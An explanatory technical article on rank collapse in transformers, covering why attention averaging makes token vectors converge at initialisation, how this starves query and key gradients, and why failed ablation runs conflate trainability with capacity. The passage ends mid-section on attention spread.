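# Signal propagation and rank collapse as causes of untrainable modified transformers

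## What does it mean for a transformer's tokens to collapse before training?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence, usually text, as a set of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model's prediction comes from the last layer. To find out what each component does, researchers delete it, freeze it at its random starting values, or replace it with something simpler. They then train the modified transformer, which sometimes learns nothing.

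Rank collapse is one possible reason a modified transformer fails to train. Before the first training step, its randomly initialised layers turn all the token vectors in a sequence into nearly the same vector. Very little useful gradient (the derivative of the model's error with respect to each weight, which the optimiser follows) then reaches some of the weights that need to change. The resulting flat training curve looks just like that of a model too limited for its task.

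### One transformer block

A transformer's embedding table assigns each of the $T$ tokens in a sequence a vector of $d$ numbers, usually with some information about the token's position added. These vectors are the rows of the $T \times d$ token matrix $X$, and row $X_t$ is the representation of token $t$. Each layer, or block, has an attention branch, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP branch, which works on each token separately.

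Attention uses learned linear maps. $W_Q$ turns each token vector into a query, $W_K$ turns it into a key, and $W_V$ turns it into a value. The score between tokens $t$ and $s$ is the dot product of $t$'s query with $s$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, which gives the attention matrix:

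$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Each row of $A$ has positive entries that sum to one. Row $t$ gives the weights for averaging all the tokens' values into the new vector for token $t$. The output projection $W_O$ then maps this average back to width $d$. Most models run several such heads in parallel, each with its own maps, and add up their projected outputs. In each head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, together called the query-key map, determine how much each token contributes, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it contributes.

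The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, the same for every token. Around each branch runs a residual connection, which adds the branch's input to its output. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the whole update from layer $\ell$ to the next is

$$Z^{\ell} = \alpha X^{\ell} + A^{\ell}X^{\ell}W_VW_O, \qquad X^{\ell+1} = \alpha Z^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(Z^{\ell}).$$

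The number $\alpha$ is the residual strength. It is 1 in an ordinary transformer and 0 when the residual connection is removed, and it may differ between the two branches. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) also puts the weight on the residual path. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the branch instead, so a stronger residual connection means a larger weight in the first paper and a smaller one in the second. The two conventions convert exactly when normalisation directly follows the sum, because the output then depends only on the ratio of the two weights, as *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) shows.

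LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the $d$ entries in a token's vector, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain, initially one, and a learned bias, initially zero. If $F$ denotes either branch, a post-norm block computes $\mathrm{LN}(\alpha X + F(X))$ and a pre-norm block computes $\alpha X + F(\mathrm{LN}(X))$. In an untrained post-norm model, every token's vector therefore leaves the block with the same length. In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the residual path, so the vectors can grow with depth.

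### How to measure collapse

A matrix has rank one when every row is a multiple of a single vector, though the rows may differ in length. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that stacked attention layers with no residual connections or MLPs tend to a narrower case in which all the rows are identical, so $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $T$ ones. LayerNorm nearly removes the difference between these two cases because it discards length, so two rows that point the same way become equal.

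Computing the rank itself is not much help. Real activations almost never have rank exactly one, so what one needs is some measure of how close they are. Dong and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top,$$

with $x$ chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. They call this the "residual", which has nothing to do with residual connections. Under the ordinary sum-of-squares norm, the best $x$ is simply the mean token $\bar{x}$ (their proof uses a different norm). The trouble with the raw distance is scale. Shrink all of $X$ by a factor of 100 and the distance shrinks by 100 too, although every angle between tokens is what it was before. For their plots of real models they accordingly divide the distance by the norm of $X$.

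The covariance of the tokens, $\frac{1}{T}X^\top X - \bar{x}\bar{x}^\top$, also depends on the scale of the activations, and more strongly, since it changes with the square of that scale. A tiny covariance may mean that the tokens have merged, or only that the activations are small. Noci and colleagues remark in passing that the covariance is zero for any rank-one matrix. This is slightly too strong, because rows that share a direction but differ in length have nonzero covariance. The error doesn't affect their theorem, which assumes identical rows.

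Token cosine similarity removes scale altogether. Giorlandino and Goldt define the overlap of two tokens as $q_{ts} = X_t\cdot X_s/d$ and divide out the lengths:

$$\rho_{ts} = \frac{q_{ts}}{\sqrt{q_{tt}\,q_{ss}}}.$$

The average of $\rho_{ts}$ over all pairs of different tokens is $\rho$. It equals 1 when all the tokens point the same way and is near 0 when they are unrelated. If the tokens have equal lengths, a line or two of algebra links it to the relative distance under the sum-of-squares norm:

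$$\frac{\|X-\mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top\|^2}{\|X\|^2} = \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)(1-\rho).$$

This is probably part of why Trochelmann and colleagues found that different collapse metrics behaved alike in practice. It also means that when $\rho = 0.99$ in a long sequence, each token is still about a tenth of its own length away from the mean. The differences between tokens are small but not zero, and how small they can get before training suffers is an empirical question.

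Cosine similarity also has limitations. It ignores length, so it treats tokens that differ only in length as identical. The average can also hide clusters. If 50 of 100 tokens are identical and the other 50 are orthogonal to every other token, $\rho$ is about 0.25, which seems healthy even though half the sequence is indistinguishable. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports such clusters, with mutual similarity 1, in GPT-2 Medium, a language model from OpenAI, and in trained vision transformers, and classifies the pattern as partial rank collapse. In causal models, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. According to Giorlandino and Goldt, collapse in these models can appear among the later tokens without affecting the whole sequence, so an average over all pairs will understate it.

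### Why anyone studies an untrained network

Practitioners usually draw each initial weight independently at random, with mean zero and a variance that keeps vectors at about the same size from layer to layer. A coordinate that sums $d$ products needs weights of variance about $1/d$, or the sum will grow or shrink at every layer. Xavier and He initialization are the standard methods for setting this variance. The embeddings are also random at first, so two different tokens start with a cosine similarity of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 0.04 for $d = 512$. If $\rho$ is 0.99 forty layers later, the untrained layers caused the increase.

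The theory of such effects began with plain fully connected networks. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, sent two inputs through the same random network and tracked two quantities, the length of each vector and the correlation between them. In very wide networks both follow deterministic rules. Length settles down within about 4 layers in their examples and correlation takes about 20. What the correlation settles to depends on a single number,

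$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}_z\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the weights, $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity, $q^*$ is the settled squared length per neuron and $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. It is the average factor by which one layer stretches the square of a small difference between inputs. With $\chi_1$ below 1, any two inputs converge as they go deeper (the ordered phase). Above 1, even nearby inputs drift apart (the chaotic phase).

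Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a prediction about training. The correlation approaches its final value exponentially, like $e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$, and in the ordered phase $\xi_c = -1/\log\chi_1$. The same $\chi_1$ governs how the squared size of the gradient changes as it passes back through the layers, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi_c$, which is about 57 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.9$. They read the 6 off their plots and had no explanation for it.

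*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects to the term "signal propagation", which came out of this work, arguing that the papers never define it and that no meaningful definition would tie it to correlation. That is a fair complaint about the slogan that networks train precisely when signals get through. It has less force if signal propagation means only how the size and similarity of representations, and the size of gradients, change from layer to layer at initialisation. Those quantities can be computed, so whether they predict successful training can be tested.

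A fully connected network handles each input alone, but a transformer's attention mixes the tokens of a sequence. Noci and colleagues therefore follow the correlation between tokens of one sequence, whereas earlier work followed the correlation between two separate inputs. Two different sequences can still collapse to two different vectors, so a collapsed model could in principle manage a task that needs only a rough average of the words, such as telling a good review from a bad one. A task that depends on the order of the tokens would be much harder for it.

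Giorlandino and Goldt showed this directly by training a 60-layer version of BERT, Google's encoder transformer, on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories. They changed only the residual strength and the scale of the initial query and key weights. Runs that began in the collapsed state failed to train, but the model did learn with settings that their theory predicts are trainable.

### What a failed run can and cannot show

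Suppose a researcher removes or freezes a component, trains the model, and finds that its score stays at chance. This result is evidence about trainability, which is whether the optimiser can reach a solution from the given initialisation in a reasonable number of steps. Whether the task needs the component is a question of capacity, which is whether any setting of the trainable weights solves the task. The researcher can conclude that the task needs the component only by assuming that the optimiser would have found a solution if one existed. Rank collapse can make that assumption false. A successful run is much easier to interpret, because it shows that a solution exists and that the optimiser can reach it.

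*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) took checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter Pythia language model and continued training with only the MLP weights trainable, only the attention weights trainable, or all weights trainable. When the sequence to be memorised appeared once in 50,000 examples, neither restricted model could memorise it. When it appeared once in 10,000, the model with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what the full model managed. The paper concludes that MLP layers are "strictly necessary" for verbatim memorisation. But the frozen-attention model had the same trainable weights in both conditions, so its failure in the first did not come from a lack of capacity. The attention-only model's failure therefore doesn't seem to prove that MLP layers are necessary, especially since it had fewer trainable weights (17% of the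 model, against 35% for the MLPs). These models started from trained checkpoints, so collapse at random initialisation is not the suspected cause, but the inference has the same gap, because a model can fail to learn something in training that it has the capacity to learn.

Chance level is the score of the best guess that ignores the information the task requires, and it has to be worked out for each task. In Dong and colleagues' task, a model predicts which points of a set lie on its convex hull. One answer is more common than the other, so their baseline always predicted the more common answer. In language modelling, a model that learns only word frequencies will beat a uniform guess by a wide margin, and its loss will fall for a while.

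*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) includes a retrieval result whose interpretation depends on the baseline. The model sees up to 30 key-value pairs and then one of the keys, and must produce the matching value. A standard transformer scored 100%, while MixiT, a variant whose attention matrix is random, fixed and independent of the input, scored 11.24%. A model that picks at random among the values in the sequence would score about 13%, if the test sequences vary in length as the training sequences do. By that standard, MixiT had learned nothing about which value belongs to which key. It appears to have learned a good deal only when compared with blind guessing among all 127 possible values, which would be right less than 1% of the time.

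The paper attributes this failure to the frozen attention scores. That explanation is better supported than most, because MixiT's design keeps tokens distinct at initialisation and every variant got its own hyperparameter search. But capacity always depends on model size. With enough width, fixed mixing followed by MLPs could in principle gather the whole sequence into one vector and look up the answer there.

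Researchers were confusing capacity with trainability before transformers existed. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) asked why gated recurrent networks such as the LSTM so reliably beat plain ("vanilla") ones, which lack multiplicative gates. They tuned each architecture on each task through hundreds to thousands of full training runs. After this tuning, all the common architectures stored roughly the same amount of information about a task, around 5 bits per parameter, and the vanilla network stored slightly more than the gated ones. But the vanilla network was far harder to train on hard tasks. With random hyperparameters, training diverged in 18.7% of runs for the eight-layer vanilla network and in 4.0% for the LSTM. Most researchers cannot run thousands of trials per architecture, and with only a handful, the vanilla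 network would have looked incapable. The capacity figures are themselves lower bounds, because they were measured on trained models and Collins and colleagues say they cannot claim to have trained any of them perfectly.

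## Why does attention without residual connections make all tokens alike?

Attention makes tokens alike because it averages them. An average lies somewhere between the things it averages, so the new vectors are closer together than the old ones, and the next layer averages them again. Take three tokens, each of which gives weight 0.5 to itself and 0.25 to each of the other two. The attention matrix is

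$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac14\, I+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each new token is therefore one quarter its old self and three quarters the mean of all three. The mean stays put and every difference between tokens shrinks fourfold. If one coordinate of the three tokens starts at 8, 4 and 0, it becomes 5, 4 and 3 after one layer and 4.25, 4 and 3.75 after two. After five layers the differences are about a thousandth of their original size.

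This leaves out the value and output maps, but making them larger does not help. Multiplying everything by 4 restores the differences between the tokens but also multiplies their mean by 4, so the tokens are just as alike relative to their size as before.

Adding a residual connection of strength 1 turns the values 8, 4 and 0 into 13, 8 and 3. The differences grow from 4 to 5, but the mean doubles, so each layer multiplies the differences relative to the mean by 1.25/2 = 0.625. They now take 15 layers to shrink to a thousandth of their original size, instead of 5. If a random map that preserves length on average follows the averaging, the factor is about 0.73, because the branch and the residual path no longer point the same way. In both cases, the residual connection slows collapse but does not stop it. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) derives the same tendency for post-norm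 models with causal attention. In these models at initialisation, attention raises token similarity at every layer despite the residual connections, and the MLPs lower it only a little.

### Why the collapse speeds up

The example keeps the attention weights fixed. A real attention head recomputes them from the tokens, and as the tokens become alike, so do their attention scores.

For example, suppose the three tokens are at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Let the score of a pair be proportional to the dot product of their offsets from the mean, scaled so that the first layer gives the same weights as before, 0.5 and 0.25. That layer makes the offsets a quarter as long. Because each score is a product of two offsets, the differences between scores become a sixteenth as large. The new weights are about 0.343 and 0.328, which is nearly a plain average, so the second layer shrinks the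 differences between tokens 69-fold. After the third layer, only about a hundred-millionth of the original difference between tokens is left, compared with a sixty-fourth if the weights had stayed fixed.

Dong and colleagues proved a general version of this. Write $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$, and measure matrices by

$$\|X\|_{1,\infty}=\sqrt{\|X\|_1\,\|X\|_\infty},$$

the geometric mean of the largest absolute column sum and the largest absolute row sum. Suppose a network consists of $L$ single-head attention layers and nothing else, and $\|W_{QK}\|_1\|W_V\|_{1,\infty}\le\beta$ in every layer. Then

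$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^L)\|_{1,\infty}\;\le\;\left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\|\mathrm{res}(X^0)\|_{1,\infty}^{\,3^L},$$

where $X^0$ is the input and $\mathrm{res}(X)$ is, as before, what remains of $X$ after subtracting the best common vector from every row. With $H$ heads per layer, $H\beta$ takes the place of $\beta$, and the condition applies to $W_VW_O$ in each head.

The proof starts by splitting the tokens into a common part and a remainder, $X=\mathbf{1}x^\top+R$. Multiplying out the scores gives four terms:

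$$XW_{QK}X^\top=\mathbf{1}x^\top W_{QK}x\mathbf{1}^\top+RW_{QK}x\mathbf{1}^\top+\mathbf{1}x^\top W_{QK}R^\top+RW_{QK}R^\top.$$

The first two terms add the same number to every score in a row, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The third term is the same in every row, so it can raise a token's score, but only equally for every token attending to it. If it were the only term left, every token would receive the same average and the collapse would be complete in one layer. Only the last term lets different tokens attend differently, and it contains $R$ twice, so halving the differences between tokens reduces it to a quarter.

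The output is the attention matrix times $\mathbf{1}x^\top+R$. The common part passes through unchanged, since each row of weights sums to one. Whatever still distinguishes the outputs comes from the differences between the rows of $A$, which are of order $R^2$, multiplied by $R$. That makes it of order $R^3$. For one layer the precise statement is

$$\|\mathrm{res}(X')\|_{1,\infty}\le\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|_{1,\infty}^3,$$

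where $X'$ is the layer's output, and applying it $L$ times gives the theorem. The exponents 1, 4, 13 and so on are the sums $1+3+9+\dots$ that build up along the way.

With $4\beta/\sqrt{d_k}=0.5$ and an initial distance of 1, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, 0.0625 after two, about 0.00012 after three and below $10^{-12}$ after four. Mathematicians knew decades earlier that products of fixed averaging matrices also converge to identical rows, but in that case the distance shrinks by a constant factor per layer. Here the factor itself shrinks with each layer, so Dong and colleagues call the rate doubly exponential.

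### When the theorem applies

If $c=4\beta/\sqrt{d_k}$ and the current distance is $r$, the next bound is $cr^3$, which is smaller than $r$ only when $cr^2<1$. If the previous example starts at 1.5 instead, the bound grows to 1.69 and then to 2.40. A growing upper bound doesn't establish whether the true distance shrinks or grows, since that distance could be anywhere below it.

Ordinary transformers are far outside the range where the bound shrinks. For 128 random tokens of width 768 with entries of unit variance, the initial distance in this norm is nearly 300. If the weights have variance 1/768 and each head has width 64, a rough calculation gives $c$ above 20. The theorem therefore does not prove that an untrained model of BERT's size collapses without its residual connections. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse well beyond it, but the evidence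 for those cases is experimental.

The condition on the weights also reflects a real exception. If the query and key weights are large enough, a token can put nearly all its attention on itself. $A$ is then close to the identity, and the tokens can stay distinct through many layers without residual connections. The proof also has a smaller gap here, because it replaces $e^x$ with $1+2x$, which is an upper bound only for $x$ up to about 1.26. The proof therefore relies on score differences being small, without stating this. The omission matters little unless the value weights are very small, since otherwise a shrinking bound already implies small score differences.

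The cubic rate also depends on every token attending to every other. Under a causal mask, which GPT-style language models use, the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token divides its attention equally between itself and the first, the difference between them halves at every layer, however alike they already are. The mask keeps the rows of $A$ different, so convergence does not accelerate as the tokens become more alike.

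Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved a slower result that covers this case. They assume that the query and key weights stay bounded and that the product of the value maps does too, and they do not need a small initial distance. Collapse follows if at least one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. The distance between tokens is at most a constant times

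$$(1-\epsilon^r)^{\ell/r}$$

after $\ell$ layers. Here $\epsilon$ is the smallest attention weight between any pair that the mask allows, and $r$ is the number of steps the influential token needs to reach the furthest one. Full and causal attention both have $r=1$. A sliding window, in which tokens attend only to their neighbours, has a larger $r$, so the bound falls more slowly.

This guarantees collapse in the limit of infinite depth, but a real model has only a few dozen layers. In the three-token example, $\epsilon=0.25$, so the bound falls by a quarter per layer, while the true differences fall by three quarters. If sharp attention lowers $\epsilon$ to one in a million, the bound takes about 700,000 layers to halve. A model without residual connections may therefore still have distinct tokens at its last layer, even if adding more layers would eventually make them collapse.

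### Short paths through the network

Dong and colleagues explain the effect of residual connections by writing the output as a sum over paths. In a network of attention layers, a path picks one head in each layer. Leaving out biases, which add the same vector to every token, the output is

$$X^L=\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L}\left(A^L_{h_L}\cdots A^1_{h_1}\right)X^0\left(W^1_{h_1}\cdots W^L_{h_L}\right),$$

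with $W_h=W_{V,h}W_{O,h}$. The matrices on the left average across tokens, and those on the right act on each token separately. A product of averaging matrices is again an averaging matrix, so each path is one long average followed by one linear map. There are $H^L$ paths, all of length $L$. The theorem does not actually depend on this decomposition, since its proof bounds one whole layer at a time.

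A residual connection gives each path the further option of skipping a layer. The number of paths that go through exactly $l$ attention heads is then

$$\binom{L}{l}H^l.$$

Adding residual connections to a six-layer network with two heads per layer increases the number of paths from 64 to 729, with lengths from 0 to 6. The single path of length 0 carries the input to the output unchanged. Dong and colleagues hypothesise that the short paths prevent collapse, while the long ones average away the differences between tokens.

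The three-token example fits this account. Each pass through attention divides differences between tokens by four, so a path of length $l$ carries $4^{-l}$ of the original difference. Over six layers with one head, these contributions add up to $1.25^6$, or about 3.8, and 90% of that comes from the 22 of the 64 paths that have length 0, 1 or 2. All 64 paths carry the mean in full, so its contributions add up to $2^6 = 64$. Relative to the mean, differences therefore shrink by a factor of $1.25/2 = 0.625$ per layer.

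On this basis, Dong and colleagues describe a transformer with residual connections as an ensemble of shallow networks. They overstate their result when they say this follows from their theorem, which concerns heads that compute their weights from tokens that have already merged. In a transformer with residual connections, the heads on a long path compute their weights from the full token matrix, which has not collapsed. A long path still averages away the differences between tokens, but the cubic acceleration need not occur. The broader idea has more support. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, finds a similar trade-off in the feedforward part of the transformer, where a stronger residual path preserves the rank of the gradient but makes the layers behave more like an ensemble and less like a composition of steps.

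Showing that residual connections can prevent collapse requires a lower bound on the distance between tokens. Dong and colleagues claim only that, for any depth, infinitely many settings of the weights give $\|\mathrm{res}(X^L)\|\ge\|\mathrm{res}(X^0)\|$. Their example sets all value weights to zero, so the attention branches add nothing and the network returns its input. This shows that depth alone does not force collapse, but it doesn't cover random weights, which are the ones that matter before training.

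The inequality also concerns the raw distances between tokens. In the three-token network with a residual connection, those distances grow by a factor of 1.25 per layer, so the network satisfies the inequality at every depth even though its tokens approach a common direction.

Dong and colleagues left a tight lower bound as an open problem. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues later proved one in *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) for networks with a weighted residual connection followed by normalisation. After $K$ layers, the squared distance is at least $a^K$ times its initial value. Their condition forces $a$ to be below 1, so this bound still shrinks exponentially with depth. The initial distance must also exceed a threshold that rises with $K$. The proof rules out collapse only at finite depth and under these conditions.

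Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that residual connections almost always prevent rank collapse, even without MLPs, but his theorem is about exact rank. Tokens can become indistinguishable for practical purposes while the exact rank stays the same. This happens in the three-token example without residual connections, because the attention matrix is invertible and so never lowers the exact rank of the token matrix. He correctly notes that the 2021 theorem covers only attention without residual connections, and that people sometimes cite it as if it covered complete transformers.

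### What MLPs can and cannot restore

An MLP gives identical outputs for identical tokens, but it can amplify a difference that still exists between tokens by up to a factor of its Lipschitz constant $\lambda$. In the version of the theorem with an MLP after each attention layer, $4H\beta\lambda/\sqrt{d_k}$ replaces $4H\beta/\sqrt{d_k}$.

In the earlier numerical case, $\lambda=1.5$ raises the three-layer bound from 0.00012 to about 0.024. With $\lambda=2$, the bound stays at 1 at every depth. Dong and colleagues conclude that more powerful MLPs slow convergence, and describe a tug-of-war between MLPs and attention. However, the bound only permits slower convergence and doesn't guarantee it. An MLP could have a large Lipschitz constant because of a direction in which the tokens hardly differ, and it would then do little to keep them distinct. Dong and colleagues also note that large constants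 make the model more sensitive to small changes in its input and make its gradients vary more.

Their paper treats LayerNorm as irrelevant to collapse, which Wu and colleagues dispute.

### Collapse in real architectures

Dong and colleagues tested their predictions on the language models BERT, XLNet and ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. They passed 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through each model, before and after training, and plotted the relative distance at each layer. Removing the residual connections made all three models collapse within a few layers. Restoring the MLPs alone did not visibly help.

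The results for the trained models call for caution because nobody retrained the models after removing the residual connections, so their MLPs received inputs unlike those in training. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and expect retraining would slow the collapse. The untrained models are better evidence of what a researcher faces when training a modified transformer from scratch, because their random weights have not adapted to anything.

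Wu and colleagues repeated the test on BERT with 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts and four attention masks. In attention-only networks, the tokens converged exponentially under every mask, with both random and pretrained weights, but more slowly when attention was local. However, they plotted raw distance, so part of the decline may only reflect smaller activations.

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Force without transmission* (2026) changes the residual connections during training, in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters. Weakening the residual connection caused collapse. With the connection intact, neither a larger initialisation nor a gradual increase in weight decay caused collapse. Restoring a weakened connection brought the rank back, but the loss did not return to that of a healthy network.

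In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a single layer without residual connections to follow two points moving along opposite arcs of a circle of radius 0.3. During training the layer always received the true positions and had to predict only the next step, which it learned almost perfectly. They then fed its predictions back in as inputs, which is equivalent to stacking many copies of the layer. With attention alone and a hidden width of 32, the two points drifted together and merged. At width 128, where the weights give a larger $\beta$, the drift was barely visible. An MLP or a residual connection also slowed or stopped the drift. Because the layer had learned its task, a failure to train cannot explain the collapse, but the experiment is very small, with two tokens in the plane.

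Their last experiment tested whether transformers really depend on short paths. They trained ordinary models of six layers, with two or three heads per layer, on three tasks:

- memorising random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences;
- sorting eight letters into alphabetical order;
- predicting which of ten points lie on the convex hull of the set.

After training, predictions were made using only the outputs of randomly chosen paths of a given length. Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull task. Longer paths did little better than chance, although the gap between them and length-1 paths was smaller on the convex hull task.

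This supports the claim that the models rely on short paths, but it is weaker evidence that the long paths fail because their tokens have merged. The experiment measured accuracy, not token similarity. The models had also learned to use all the paths together, so a path may do badly in isolation because it served only to correct the others. The path of length 0 carried no useful information about any of the tasks, even though it preserves every difference between the tokens. This is probably because, as Dong and colleagues suggest, it never combines information from different tokens.

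## How does collapse at initialisation stop a model from learning?

If all the tokens entering an attention branch are identical, it makes no difference which of them each token attends to. The token matrix is then $X=\mathbf{1}x^\top$, and because every row of the attention matrix sums to one, $A\mathbf{1}=\mathbf{1}$. With $\mathcal L$ for the loss,

$$AXW_VW_O=A\mathbf{1}\,x^\top W_VW_O=\mathbf{1}\,x^\top W_VW_O,$$

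$$\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_Q}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_K}=0.$$

The query and key weights influence the output only through $A$, which no longer affects it. The same argument applies to multiple heads and to causal masks. A residual connection around the branch doesn't change this, because the added $X$ does not depend on that branch's attention weights.

### What a collapsed model can still learn

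The value and output maps, the MLPs and the final layer that turns token vectors into predictions still receive gradient, but only of a limited kind. Let $G_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the branch's output for token $t$. The gradient for the product $W_VW_O$ is then

$$(AX)^\top G = x\sum_t G_t^\top,$$

which contains only the sum of the errors over all positions. If the loss would fall by raising a coordinate at one position and by lowering it equally at another, the two cancel. The same goes for any later MLP and for the final layer, since they too have the same input at every position.

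Collapse limits what a language model can learn in training, because a collapsed model predicts the same distribution $p$ over the vocabulary at every position. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the error at position $t$ is $p-y_t$, where $y_t$ has a one for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. Summed over $T$ positions, the error is $Tp$ minus the number of times each token occurs, which is zero once $p$ matches the token frequencies. If there are four possible tokens with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the loss starts near 2 bits per token, the loss from guessing uniformly. It then falls to 1.75 bits and stays there, even if the context fully determines every token.

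Different sequences can still collapse to different vectors, so the model may also learn that an article about football contains football words, but not which word goes where.

The first layer is a partial exception, because its input token embeddings are still distinct. However, the errors reach it only after passing back through the layers above. In the backward pass, attention multiplies the errors by $A^\top$. If $A$ is uniform, this replaces each token's error with the average over all tokens, so without residual connections, all tokens in a sequence receive nearly the same correction.

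### When tokens are similar but not identical

Real tokens are never exactly identical, so it matters how quickly the query and key gradients shrink as tokens become alike. Noci and colleagues calculated this for the attention output $S=AXW_V$ under the assumption that $A$ is uniform. If $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the variances of the initial value weights and of the query and key weights, the expected squared derivatives are

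$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\right\|^2=dT\;\mathbb E\|\bar x\|^2,$$

$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\|^2=\frac{\sigma_v^2\sigma_k^2d}{T^2}\;\mathbb E\left[\|X\|^2\,\|X^\top X-T\bar x\bar x^\top\|^2\right].$$

The value derivative depends on the mean token, whereas the query and key derivatives depend on the covariance of the tokens, which is zero when the tokens are identical. Uniform attention is an approximation in general, although Noci and colleagues found that their formulas stayed close to simulations at a key length of about 512. It is exact when the tokens have fully collapsed, because identical tokens have identical scores.

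For Gaussian tokens with unit variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the formulas become

$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\right\|^2=d^2\left(1+\rho(T-1)\right),$$

$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\|^2=\frac{T-1}{T}(1-\rho)^2\,d(T+d).$$

For 128 tokens of width 512, taking square roots gives these typical sizes:

| Token similarity $\rho$ | Value derivative | Query derivative | Value ÷ query |
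|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 570 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4,112 | 285 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 5,498 | 57 | 96 |
| 0.99 | 5,764 | 5.7 | 1,011 |

The growing value derivative does not help token-specific learning, because it grows only in the direction that the tokens share, where errors from different positions cancel.

The derivatives also depend differently on the size of the activations. Halving every activation halves the value derivative but divides the query derivative by eight. Noci and colleagues suggest this is one reason normalisation helps, since it fixes the size of the activations.

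In untrained post-norm networks up to 300 layers deep, query and key gradients shrank with depth relative to the first layer, while value gradients grew. In a second experiment, post-norm models of 6 to 24 layers learned to translate German into English using the Adam optimiser. When the attention and MLP branches had full weight, deeper models started with more closely aligned tokens and were harder to train. Multiplying the branches by $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, kept the tokens apart.

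Noci and colleagues argue that collapse is harder to escape when it extends over many layers. They acknowledge that a model's early layers still have distinct tokens and could learn to keep them distinct in later layers, which might let the model escape quickly. Their training runs are consistent with their argument but don't isolate the cause, because reducing the weight of a branch also changes how strongly each update affects the output.

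### Unequal gradients and the choice of optimiser

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every weight. If the gradients for the value weights are a hundred times larger than those for the query weights, a learning rate that is safe for the value weights barely changes the query weights. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, which largely removes the imbalance.

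Noci and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains why transformers usually need adaptive optimisers such as Adam. In a small encoder, they found that Adam gave query weights larger effective learning rates than value weights. The gap widened with depth but stayed nearly constant throughout training.

To test the idea, they multiplied the attention scores by a constant chosen to make the initial query and value gradients about equal. They then trained translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers, and averaged the results over five runs. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations:

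| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SGD, post-norm | 31.36 |
| SGD, no normalisation, scaled branches | 32.79 |
| The same, with rescaled attention scores | 35.69 |
| Adam, post-norm | 35.39 |
| Adam, pre-norm | 35.10 |

Rescaling the scores added 2.9 points and brought SGD level with Adam. This is better evidence for the gradient account than the depth experiment, because the two models differ in only one constant. But that constant affects more than the gradients, since it also makes the initial attention less uniform. Plain SGD still reached 31 points, so unequal gradients made these fairly shallow models worse but not untrainable.

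Adam doesn't fix severe collapse, because it can enlarge the updates to the query weights but can't make the output more sensitive to those weights. At $\rho=0.99$ in the first table, a typical change to the query weights moves the attention output about a thousand times less than an equally large change to the value weights. This probably helps explain why Giorlandino and Goldt's collapsed 60-layer model failed even though they trained it with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

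### Small gradients even when tokens are distinct

Giorlandino and Goldt found that query and key gradients can also vanish when the tokens are different, provided that attention is nearly uniform and the sequence is long. They describe how spread out a row of attention is by

$$Y^{(r)}=\sum_s A_{ts}^r.$$

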